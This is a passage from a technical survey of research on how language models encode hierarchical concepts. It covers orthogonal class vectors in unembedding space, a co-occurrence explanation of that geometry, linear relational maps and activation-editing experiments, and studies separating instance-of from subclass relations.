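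The class vector for animal is thus a summary of the vectors for dogs, eels and so on, as WordNet lists them. The vector for the token "animal" has no special role. In the terms used earlier, the method represents a class by its extension, at least as far as single words can stand in for it, and the researchers supply that extension. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would get the same vector. (Studies that describe a class by its attributes, each of which marks off one side of the space, come later.)

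To test whether such vectors exist, Park and colleagues fitted each one to 70% of a class's words and measured the held-out 30% on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most classes, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members also fell close to 0. This is good evidence that class membership is readable from the unembedding vectors, since a direction fitted to some animal words also distinguishes other animal words from random ones.

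The similarities between class vectors also roughly matched WordNet's tree. Siblings such as mammal and bird had similar vectors, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. The similarity between parents and children remained after shuffling, because the words for mammals are among the words for animals whatever vectors they have.

Park and colleagues then added the vector for a broad contrast, such as plant versus animal, to the final state h and measured the change in the log odds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this change over all pairs of words, for the broad contrast and for a contrast inside one of its classes.

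| Contrast added to h | Change in that contrast | Contrast inside one class | Change in that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrow contrasts barely changed on average, but individual pairs changed more. The standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds between a typical mammal word and a typical reptile word changed by a factor of about three in one direction or the other. The odds between plants and animals changed by a factor of about 170.

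This intervention, as Park and colleagues call it, isn't evidence that a model uses the class vector. As they point out, the change is c · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)) for any text, so one can compute it from the unembedding vectors without running the model. They also intervene after the last layer, where the model only has to score the tokens. They computed the class vectors in this experiment from the full word lists, including the words they then measured.

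The central prediction is that c(parent) is at a right angle to c(child) − c(parent). The cosine between them was close to zero across the noun and verb hierarchies in Gemma and the noun hierarchy in Llama. It was not close to zero in Gemma when Park and colleagues centred the unembedding vectors but did not whiten them.

### Would any set of words do?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, vectors are often nearly at right angles by chance. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these chance right angles and the whitening step together produce Park and colleagues' results for almost any set of words.

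Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on two new word lists. The first grouped emotion words into categories such as joy, sadness and anger. Joy and sadness are opposites, so they expected joy words to have negative values along the sadness direction, but the values centred on zero. The second list had five categories of random objects, one of which included toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. These nonsense categories showed the same right angles and simplices as the animal categories. The animal categories also kept their geometry when they replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones.

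*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* includes a toy example that makes the reason clear. Imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions. Whitening puts the six vectors at right angles, and we can give each a length of 1. Now invent a class "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a subclass "lant" that contains only a. The class vectors are the averages of their members, so blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and lant = a. Then

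blegg · lant = 1/3 and blegg · blegg = 3/9 = 1/3

blegg · lant equals blegg · blegg, so blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0. This is the right angle that Park and colleagues predict, here in a made-up hierarchy. (The original example uses the sum a + b + c, for which the equality fails, but Park and colleagues' rule about length requires the average.) Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't put all of its vectors at right angles to each other, but it can bring most pairs close to a right angle.

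Park and colleagues' paper contains some controls for this problem. In one, they swapped each class's parent for a randomly chosen class, and the cosine moved far from zero. They take this as a sign that high-dimensional geometry isn't the explanation, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the contrast is nearly trivial. If r is the vector of the random parent, it will be close to a right angle with the child's vector, and so

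r · (child − r) ≈ 0 − ‖r‖²

This is negative for any r. If the two vectors have equal length, the cosine is about −0.71, and nonsense classes would give the same result.

The shuffled vectors make a more useful control. Shuffling removed any relation between words and their vectors, yet the cosine between parent and refinement was still close to zero. Park and colleagues attribute this to the same overlap as in the toy example, since the child's words are also part of the parent's average. To reduce this overlap, they drew a separate random 70% of the words for each class. The cosine then stayed close to zero for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones, roughly nine times the standard deviation expected by chance. They conclude that the right angles do reflect meaning.

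The control may show something simpler than a right angle, because sampling noise can pull the cosine below zero. When each class has its own sample of words, the parent's average contains noise that the child's average only partly shares, so the noise adds more to parent · parent than to parent · child. Shuffled vectors contain only noise. With plain averages of unrelated vectors, the expected cosine is about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many, close to what Park and colleagues found. The real vectors avoid this drop if the members of a class share a component that is large compared with the noise. The control therefore mostly confirms the held-out test's result that words in the same class resemble each other.

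The right angle is less informative than it appears. If sibling classes don't overlap and together make up their parent, the parent's average is a weighted average of theirs. The dot products of the parent with the refinements then have a weighted average of zero, whatever the vectors are. Individual dot products could still be far from zero, for instance if mammals were more typical animals than insects and had much higher values along the animal direction. The small cosines suggest that such values are uncommon, which is a real but modest finding.

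A reader's comment under *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that the axes in both the original plots and Golechha and colleagues' nonsense plots come from the same words that the plots display, so the mammals had to land in the region for mammals and the nonsense words in theirs. The nonsense plots therefore show that the original plots are weak evidence, but they don't show that real classes are no different from nonsense ones. A nonsense class should fail the held-out test, because the vectors for "toaster" and "penguin" don't help find "cactus". Park and colleagues' shuffled classes, which are in effect nonsense classes, did fail it.

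Nothing similar supports the simplex finding. Almost any handful of vectors in 2,048 dimensions will form the corners of a simplex, so finding one is not evidence about language. Two findings remain to be explained. Members of a class have similar unembedding vectors, and so do sibling classes.

### Geometry from co-occurrence

Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart offer an explanation in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They begin with how often words appear near each other in text. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P(i) the probability of word i by itself. They define

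M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

This is zero if two words occur together exactly as often as their separate frequencies predict, and positive if they occur together more often. It lies between −2 and 2.

Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns one vector for each word from the words around it. In effect, it fits the vectors so that their dot products match M as closely as possible. With a limited number of dimensions, the best match comes from the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one for each word, that keeps its shape when we multiply it by M. The eigenvalue is the factor by which M scales the pattern, and it also measures how much the word vectors vary along that pattern.

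Nava and Wyart assume that M depends only on the distance d between two words in WordNet, counted in hypernym links, and shrinks as d grows. In English Wikipedia, the average of M does shrink with distance, and it follows a simple curve:

f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d)

This gives an average of 1.97 for a word paired with itself, 0.57 for words one link apart, and 0.17, 0.05 and 0.01 for words two, three and four links apart, though individual pairs vary. Nava and Wyart also found that M fell with distance among pairs whose closest common ancestor was at the same depth, so the decline isn't just a side effect of nearby words sharing a more specific ancestor.

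### A worked example with seven words

The example tree has organism at the top, plant and animal below it, flower and tree below plant, and bird and fish below animal. M therefore has seven rows and seven columns, and each entry is f(d) for the words in its row and column.

Start with the pattern that gives +1 to bird, −1 to fish and 0 to every other word. To multiply it by M, we add up the contributions that each word receives. Bird receives f(0) from itself and −f(2) from fish, which is two links away:

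1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

Fish receives −1.80 for the same reason. Every other word is equally far from bird and from fish, so its two contributions cancel. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 1.80, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The split between flower and tree has the same eigenvalue by symmetry.

For the split at the root, take +1 for plant, +0.87 for flower and for tree, −1 for animal, −0.87 for bird and for fish, and 0 for organism. Plant receives contributions from itself, its two kinds, animal, and animal's two kinds:

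1.967 + 2(0.87)(0.572) − 0.166 − 2(0.87)(0.048) = 2.71

The same sum for flower gives 2.71 × 0.87, and the other words follow by symmetry, so the eigenvalue is 2.71. It is larger than 1.80 because plant, flower and tree are all on the same side of the split and reinforce each other, whereas the split between bird and fish has only one word on each side.

The largest of the seven eigenvalues is 3.47, and its pattern is positive for every word, so it doesn't separate the branches. The next largest are the root split, at 2.71, and the two lower splits, both at 1.80. The remaining eigenvalues are 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, and their patterns contrast words at different levels. The pattern at 1.73 gives organism the opposite sign from the four narrowest words, so it roughly measures how general a word is. This measure comes from co-occurrence alone, and a hypernymy probe could use it as a shortcut.

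Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for complete binary trees of any depth and for any f that is positive and decreasing. The leading pattern has the same sign everywhere, and the main patterns that separate branches run from broad splits to fine ones. The proof works because the matrix for a small split is contained in the matrix for a larger one, and extending such a matrix to more levels can't lower its largest eigenvalue. The result also holds for regular trees in which every class has three or more subclasses. WordNet isn't regular, so the theory is an approximation for real vocabularies.

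"Broad before fine" describes how much the finished vectors vary along each pattern, not the order in which a model learns the classes. It therefore doesn't conflict with Orhan and colleagues' evidence that Pythia didn't learn the broad classes of mammals first.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory on more than one tree, Nava and Wyart selected nouns that are single tokens in Gemma and have a clear main sense, which gave 11,735 word senses. From these they sampled binary trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each of the 21 root concepts that had enough words below them. For each tree, they compared the top k eigenvectors that f predicts with the top k eigenvectors of the actual word vectors:

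overlap(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²

The columns of U and V are the two sets of eigenvectors. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and about k/15 if one set is random. The comparison uses whole sets because tied eigenvalues, such as the two equal to 1.80, leave the individual eigenvectors undetermined.

They built word2vec-style vectors directly from the Wikipedia counts and took the unembedding vectors from Gemma 2B. Both sets overlapped with the predictions much more than shuffled vectors did. Both sets also did better than a stricter baseline that kept each tree's 15 vectors but rearranged them within the tree. The results held for a different form of f, and for most of the 144 root concepts large enough for a seven-word tree.

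Gemma's vectors gave similar results without whitening, even though Golechha and colleagues attribute the right angles partly to whitening. Other methods seem to depend more on whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors found no meaningful features.

The theory fits activations inside the network less well. When Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words as input and took activations from the middle layer, the overlap was much weaker, though still above the baselines. The models may arrange these vectors in some other way, or a single word without a sentence may be a poor way to elicit the predicted arrangement.

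To revisit Park and colleagues' right angles, Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors from f and the WordNet tree, so the only information from real text was the two fitted numbers in f. They estimated class vectors with Park and colleagues' method, including the separate 70% samples. The cosines between parent and refinement were close to zero, as they were for Gemma. Using random parents moved the cosines away from zero, which proves little for the reason given earlier, but shuffling all the vectors also moved them away from zero. The artificial class vectors also picked out held-out members of their classes. The artificial results varied more than Gemma's.

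The small tree shows where this comes from. If we keep every eigenvector, the dot products of the artificial vectors are values of f, so the cosine between bird and fish is 0.166/1.967, about 0.08, compared with less than 0.01 between bird and flower. These cosines are small, but they grow when we average over classes with many words, because the shared part remains and the rest mostly cancels. The artificial vectors reproduce both findings that the high-dimension objection did not undermine. The right angles are only approximate. With plain averages as class vectors, the cosine between animal and the refinement from animal to bird is about −0.04. Park and colleagues would attribute such a departure to noise, but it occurs here in a model without noise.

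### Where the geometry comes from and whether a model uses it

We therefore don't need a mechanism specific to hierarchies to explain this geometry. Word vectors that only record which words occur near each other would also have it, provided that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often. Nava and Wyart conclude that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The claim that function doesn't drive it goes beyond their evidence, because their theory covers word2vec-style vectors and, as they acknowledge, nobody has yet extended it to the way transformers learn. A transformer could still develop this geometry partly because it helps predict the next word.

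A model could use this geometry even if it began as a by-product of word statistics. Suppose a text makes it likely that the next word names an animal, but leaves open which one. If all animal words share a component, the model can raise their scores together by moving h in a single direction. To find out whether models do this, researchers have to examine how the earlier layers compute h, but Park and colleagues' whitening applies only to the final layer. Their method is also limited to single tokens, so it cannot place Babe Ruth under baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out this limitation, then turns to linear maps in the intermediate layers.

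## Linear maps from a concept to its class, tested by editing activations

Suppose a model reads "By profession, Babe Ruth was a". In the middle layers, the residual stream at "Ruth" contains a vector s. At the end of the prompt, the last layer produces a vector o, from which the model predicts the next token. Many non-linear steps lie between the two. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one affine map, which multiplies s by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b, could replace them:

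o ≈ Ws + b

In the early 2000s, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed representing relations as matrices, a method they called linear relational embeddings. Hernandez and colleagues showed how to calculate such a matrix from a trained transformer without training a probe.

Let F be the model's own computation of o from s. Near any one subject s₀, its best linear approximation is

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

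J is the Jacobian of F at s₀, a matrix that records how fast each number in the output changes as each number in the input changes. It differs from subject to subject, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight examples of a relation:

W = mean of J(i), and b = mean of [F(s(i)) − J(i)s(i)]

If F is close to affine for this relation, the averages should also work for a ninth subject. In practice, W produces too small a change in o, so the method multiplies W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model). A map counts as faithful to the extent that its top token for new subjects matches the model's top token.

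The map also suggests how to edit s. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, take o from Davis and o′ from a guitarist such as Cat Stevens, then find the change in s that would produce the difference:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

An exact inverse works badly here. If W multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.01, the inverse divides by those factors, so an error of 0.1 in o′ − o becomes 0.01 along the first and 10 along the second. Hernandez and colleagues therefore keep only the directions that W stretches most, which gives a low-rank pseudo-inverse, W†. They count an edit as successful if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction.

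For GPT-J, the linear maps' faithfulness exceeded 60% on almost half of 47 relations. No linear method tested exceeded 6% on the relation between a company and its chief executive, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly. Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, with the layer and rank chosen for edit success. Results were lower for the taxonomic example, which used the prompt "By profession, {} is a": faithfulness was 46% and edit success was 58%.

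Hernandez and colleagues also checked whether their edits simply write the answer into the subject's vector. They replaced s with o′, and separately with the unembedding vector of the new answer. Neither replacement acted like the edit computed from the map, which had nearly the same effect as replacing Davis's vector with Stevens's. The later layers therefore seem to use the edited vector as a description of the subject.

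### One direction per class

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the inverse to find a direction for each possible answer. For "located in France", they take the activations of "France" in prompts about French places, run them backwards through the map, average the results and scale the average to length 1:

v(France) ∝ mean of W†(o − b)

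These directions can classify a new city by country. The predicted country is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with the city's activation vector. Subtracting the "located in England" direction from the activations at "London" and adding the "located in France" direction makes the model output that London is in France.

Chanin and colleagues changed the original method to average over all tokens of the answer, which allows answers of more than one token, such as "baseball player". They also took o from a layer before the last, which improved classification. On Llama 2 7B, their directions had an accuracy of 0.81 and an edit success of 0.78. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, scored 0.73 and 0.69 when trained on the same activations.

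As s was taken from later layers, reading accuracy rose, up to layer 19 of 32, while edit success fell. The paper suggests that vectors from early layers don't yet contain enough information about the subject to classify it well.

A relation may still be readable when the Jacobian method gives a poor result. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call the Jacobian approximation "crude" and instead train a linear probe to match the model's probabilities for a set of possible answers. Their probe found linear structure that the Jacobian method missed, though they tested properties of sentences, such as tense and truthfulness, and the results varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the question. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for facts about people, companies, buildings and films. Its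 trained probes recovered answers from subject vectors far better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer, even for relations where earlier work with Jacobians had found no linear encoding. However, a trained probe may learn some of the relation itself instead of reading it from the model, a problem the Jacobian method avoids.

### Five hierarchies, one map for each step

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Masaki Sakata and colleagues, applies Chanin and colleagues' method to whole hierarchies. The method uses activations from the middle of the network, so unlike Park and colleagues' method, it isn't limited to single tokens.

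Sakata and colleagues built five hierarchies in which every item has exactly one parent. The largest groups about 28,000 places into countries, then regions, then continents. Another has 4,464 research topics at its lowest level. The other three cover 461 organisms, 235 organisations and 224 people. For people and organisations, they generated candidate entries with GPT-5 and kept those that exist in Wikidata.

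Each step up a hierarchy has its own map, such as one from a city to its country and another from a country to its region. Sakata and colleagues estimated each map from eight examples and averaged the results over five random draws. They held out whole branches of each hierarchy for testing. For places, the training examples came from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test examples from Asia and Africa. They therefore fitted the city map without any Asian city, and found the direction for Japan by running the activations of "Japan" backwards through that map.

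They also dropped every item that the model got wrong in a multiple-choice question with up to five options. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 202 of the 224 people but only 1,959 of the 4,464 research topics. The scores thus describe how a model encodes class memberships it can identify, not its accuracy in identifying them. The model probably got some of the remaining topics right by guessing.

Their example of an edit uses the prompt "Paris is part of". At the last token of "Paris", they change the activations h at every layer:

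h ← h + β‖h‖ · (v(part of Germany) − v(part of France))

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and the constant β sets the size of the edit relative to it. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France". This is an easier test than Hernandez and colleagues', because an edit that only suppressed "France" would pass even if the model answered "Spain". Some edits do change the answer. After editing, Llama 3.1 8B placed the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan and identified the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but it still identified LeBron James as a basketball player when the target was tennis.

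The first table compares the linear maps with two baselines on Llama 3.1 8B. "Averaging" uses the mean activation vector of a class's members as the direction for that class, and "SVM" is a linear support vector machine. An SVM can't predict a class that was missing from its training data, so Sakata and colleagues let it train on some of the test items.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy: map | SVM | Averaging | Edit success: map | SVM | Averaging |
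|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The maps did best in every domain on both measures, despite the SVM's advantage. For people, the SVM's accuracy was fairly good (0.63), but its edits worked only half as often as the map's. So a direction can separate the classes fairly well without having much effect on later layers.

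The accuracies should be read with some caution because they average over levels with very different numbers of classes. If the only candidates at the top level of the places test are Asia and Africa, random guessing would be right half the time. A correct step also doesn't guarantee that the next one is correct. For instance, the directions put dolphin under Cetacea, but the next step up led to fish instead of mammal.

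### Four models and two kinds of prompt

The second table covers only the items that all four models answered correctly, so its figures for Llama 3.1 8B differ from those above. Each cell gives accuracy, then edit success.

| Model | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.14 | 0.92, 0.69 | 0.96, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.65 |
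| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.64 | 0.96, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.19 | 0.92, 0.46 | 0.98, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.12 | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.90, 0.46 | 0.80, 0.12 |

Accuracy is fairly similar across the models, but edit success varies more. The clearest example is Qwen3 14B on organisms, where the directions identify the right class 80% of the time but edits along them work only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations driving this model's predictions may not be linear.

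The prompt format may also explain the low edit success. Sakata and colleagues give "Paris is part of" as their example, but the scores in both tables come from multiple-choice prompts, which list the possible parents and require the model to pick one. They also tested plain sentences such as "{} is a". With these, Qwen3 14B's edit success was 0.47 on organisms and 0.78 on people, compared with multiple-choice scores of 0.12 and 0.28 on the model's own full set of items. Because the failure shrinks this much when the prompt changes, it is weak evidence about how the model stores the class. The model may use these directions to complete a sentence but rely more on something else to compare listed options.

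Llama 3.1 8B also did better with plain sentences, with edit success ranging from 0.57 for research topics to 0.92 for people. The baselines improved too: averaging rose from 0.10 to 0.70 for people, and for Qwen3 14B it beat the map on organisms, 0.54 to 0.47. The map's large advantage in the first table is therefore partly due to the multiple-choice format.

The results also don't show that larger models encode classes less linearly. On organisms, the larger model of each family had lower edit success in the second table, but with plain sentences Llama 3.1 8B did better than Llama 3.2 3B (0.80 against 0.72).

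### Readability transfers, but edits mostly don't

To test whether the models encode hierarchy in a general way, Sakata and colleagues fitted a map in one domain and applied it to another. For example, a map fitted on places can turn the activations for "baseball player" into a direction to compare with the activations for Babe Ruth. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but edit success fell sharply, and for some pairs the edits almost never worked.

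*言語モデルに線形に内在する階層的概念*, a Japanese conference paper on the same method by 坂田 (Sakata), Heinzerling and colleagues, reports that edits also became much weaker when a map was moved to a different level of the hierarchy.

This is direct evidence that a class can be readable along a direction that the model hardly uses. It also makes the successes within a domain more convincing, because directions from the wrong domain should have worked as well if any disturbance to the activations could change the answer. Part of the gap may still come from differences between the tests. To classify Babe Ruth correctly, the direction for baseball player only has to score slightly higher than its rivals, whereas an edit has to overcome the lead of the model's original answer.

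*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) found that maps for one relation often work for another, and proposes that they extract coarse properties of the subject instead of decoding a particular relation. For example, the maps for a fruit's inside and outside colours were each right only about 30% of the time, and did about as well when swapped. A map made for places might likewise classify people by detecting only a broad resemblance between the activations for "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player". One could check this by using the activations for "baseball player" as the direction, without any map, but neither of Sakata and colleagues' baselines does so.

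Another result suggests that the relation itself matters less than one might think. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) studied why linear maps work for some relations and not others, using OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. A map from countries to their capitals gave the same answer as the model 87.5% of the time, but a map from people to their fathers did so only 7.5% of the time. They then took the prompt "{} is known for" and averaged its Jacobians over entities of the same type, such as countries. Applying the average matrix to one country's activations ranks the tokens that the model is ready to produce about that country, without using any information about capitals or any other relation. The higher this ranking placed the model's answers for a relation, the better the map for that relation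 tended to work, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

A linear map thus tends to recover a relation's answer when that answer is among the things associated with the subject. The number of possible answers also matters. The maps did better than predicted for the gender of a name, which has only two possible answers, and worse than predicted for parents and chief executives, which have hundreds.

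Both factors would favour Sakata and colleagues' data on people. Lionel Messi is famous for being a soccer player, so a model probably associates his name with that class, and there were only 35 such classes to choose from. The high accuracy for people may therefore reflect what the model associates with individuals like Messi more than any general representation of class membership.

### The size and shape of the encoding

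Sakata and colleagues also varied the rank of W†, the number of directions kept in the inverse. Accuracy and edit success peaked at a rank of about 150 to 250, in models whose activations have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. They conclude that hierarchical information is concentrated in a small subspace. However, Chanin and colleagues found a similar peak, near 200, for Llama 2 7B on many kinds of relations, including adjectives and their superlatives. The peak may be due more to the method than to the hierarchies, since keeping too many directions brings back the noise that the low-rank inverse was meant to remove.

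The subspaces differ between domains. Sakata and colleagues compared pairs of maps by measuring the overlap between the input directions to which each map responds most strongly, using Nava and Wyart's formula for eigenvectors. The overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them. This fits the failure of transferred edits, since an edit built from places would mostly change parts of Babe Ruth's vector that don't affect his profession.

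Two hierarchies could still have the same shape in different subspaces. When Sakata and colleagues plotted the class directions, those from the same branch formed clusters, and directions within a branch were often arranged by depth. To compare shapes without matching individual points, they used persistent homology. This method places a ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. The radii at which clusters merge and loops appear and fill in summarise the shape of the cloud, and a distance between two such summaries measures how different the shapes are.

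The mean distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains, and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies have a broadly similar shape across domains.

The two kinds of point cloud differ in more than hierarchy, which weakens the comparison. The class directions had passed through the inverse map and had length 1, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the model. Some of the difference between 1.88 and 4.87 could come from this processing. A fairer control would be to put random groups of items through the same procedure and check whether the resulting shapes also resembled each other. The claim of a shared shape is therefore much less secure than the finding that the subspaces differ.

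### Evidence of use, but only for answering

Within a domain, these edits show that models use the encoded class to answer, at least some of the time. They are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy or an edit to the final state would be, because they change activations at the name, and the model still has to carry that change forward to the answer. But the success score doesn't measure whether the edit also changes other facts, such as Hank Aaron's birthplace.

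The edits don't show that the model uses a concept's parent to infer other facts. Sakata and colleagues prompted the model for the parent and scored only whether the stated parent changed. If the model used Silvassa's country to infer other facts, changing the country from India to Japan should also change the model's answer about Silvassa's region from Southern to Eastern Asia.

They also use ⊂ for different relations in their data. Paris is part of France, and panther is a subclass of Carnivora. Among people, the first step is instance-of (Babe Ruth to baseball player) and the next is subclass (baseball player to athlete). A map that works at only one depth may therefore be specific to the depth or to the relation.

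## Studies that separate individuals from classes

A model could link both Babe Ruth and catchers to baseball players without representing any difference between the two links, perhaps recording only that each goes with a broader term. To test whether a model encodes instance-of separately from the subclass relation, a study has to include both individuals and narrower classes and rule out easy ways of telling them apart.

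The easiest way to tell individuals from classes is by their names. Individuals in these datasets nearly always have proper names, with capital letters and often several tokens, whereas most classes have lowercase common nouns. A probe that distinguishes "Babe Ruth, baseball player" from "catcher, baseball player" may therefore be detecting a capital letter. Lowercasing everything wouldn't solve the problem, because proper names and common nouns also appear in different contexts. People write "a catcher" and "two catchers", but rarely "a Babe Ruth".

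A name can also reveal an individual's class. "Lake Geneva" contains the word "lake", and other names carry subtler cues. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that models often mistake a person's name for a place or organisation when it resembles the name of one. A model that relies on such cues could score well on instance-of tests without knowing anything about the individuals.

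Models represent particular individuals to some extent. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that five transformers tend to place mentions of the same entity close together and mentions of different entities apart, and that a small linear subspace in the early layers holds much of this information. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for common names, the middle-layer vector at the last token is enough to recover the whole name. So the vector at "Ruth" can identify Babe Ruth, but it also carries the form of his name, which a test of instance-of needs to exclude.

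### An early comparison on static vectors

Boleda, Gupta and Padó (2017), in *Instances and Concepts in Distributional Space*, compared the two relations directly, using fixed word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They used WordNet to collect 7,106 instance-of pairs, such as Mozart and composer, and 7,622 subclass pairs, such as chemist and scientist. For each true pair, they made three false ones: one with a wrong class, one in reverse order, and one that joined two individuals or two classes at random.

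A logistic regression was trained to accept the true pairs and reject the false ones. No individual or hyponym in the test set appeared in the training set. The table gives the best F-score among three ways of combining the vectors. An F-score balances the share of accepted pairs that are true against the share of true pairs accepted. The middle column shows the results of a simple rule that uses only capital letters and guesses when there are none.

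| False pairs | Instance-of | Instance-of, capitals only | Subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class (Mozart, garden) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Reversed (composer, Mozart) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Two individuals or two classes | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| All three kinds | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Boleda and colleagues conclude that instance-of is easier to detect than hypernymy. But for reversed pairs, the classifier only needs to identify which word is the name, and the capitalization rule does this perfectly. A classifier given only the first word's vector scored 0.96, compared with 0.65 on subclass pairs, where neither word is a name.

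The pairs with a wrong class are a better test, because both the true and the false pairs join a name to a common noun. Accepting every pair gives an F-score of 0.67 when half of them are true, so 0.79 is a real improvement for instance-of, and 0.57 for the subclass relation is worse than accepting everything. But the classifier can't have reached 0.79 by checking whether the individual fits the class. When it receives the two vectors side by side, it computes

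score(x, c) = v · x + w · c + b

where x is the vector for the individual and c the vector for the class. The score is the sum of one number for the individual and another for the class, so for any two pairs

score(Mozart, composer) + score(Vancouver, city) = score(Mozart, city) + score(Vancouver, composer)

If both true pairs score above zero, at least one of the false pairs must too. Using the difference between the vectors has the same limitation. Squared differences avoid it because (x − c)² contains the product of x and c, but adding the squared differences gave 0.78, which is no better.

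The classifier probably relied on lexical memorisation, as some hypernym detectors did. Boleda and colleagues used different individuals for training and testing, but the same classes could appear in both. Each class in the instance-of data appears in about 13 true pairs, compared with about three for each hypernym. They rule out memorisation because a classifier given a single vector scored only 0.32, but that vector was the individual's, so the check couldn't detect a bias towards certain classes.

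### A stricter follow-up

Gupta, Boleda and Padó removed this shortcut in a second study, *Instantiation* (2018). They used 5,469 instance-of pairs from WordNet, mostly people and places, and allowed no individual or class to appear in both training and test. They also added harder false pairs, such as George Washington and astronomer, in which the wrong class is of the same broad kind as the right one.

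Logistic regression still detected reversed pairs easily (0.96), but its score on pairs with a wrong class fell to 0.55, below the 0.67 for accepting everything. A network with one hidden layer, which can compare the two vectors, scored 0.85 when the wrong class could be anything, as in Mumbai and statesman. Its score was only 0.70 when the wrong class was of the same broad kind as the right one, so it could barely tell that Washington wasn't an astronomer.

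Its mistakes often came from words that share a topic. A similar network with two hidden layers classified the Cheshire Cat as a writer, presumably because people discuss him in the context of literature. In the earlier study, the classifier labeled Franz Kafka a statesman. One would expect such errors if the vectors encode relatedness to a broader term more reliably than membership in it.

Gupta and colleagues also tried replacing the vector for each class noun, such as "scientist", with the average of the vectors for known members of the class, leaving out the test names. This raised the one-layer network's score on the hardest pairs from 0.71 to 0.79, counting only the 159 classes with at least five members. On average, the vector for an individual was also more similar to the vectors for other members of its class (cosine 0.22) than to the vector for the class noun (0.16).

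If names tend to resemble other names, that could explain the cosines but not all of the improvement, since both the right and the wrong class were now averages of names. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may still come from differences in how people use proper and common nouns, not from a difference between individuals and classes. They didn't repeat the comparison with hypernymy, so we don't know whether instance-of would still look easier under the stricter conditions.

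### Type facts and subclass facts in BERT and ChatGPT

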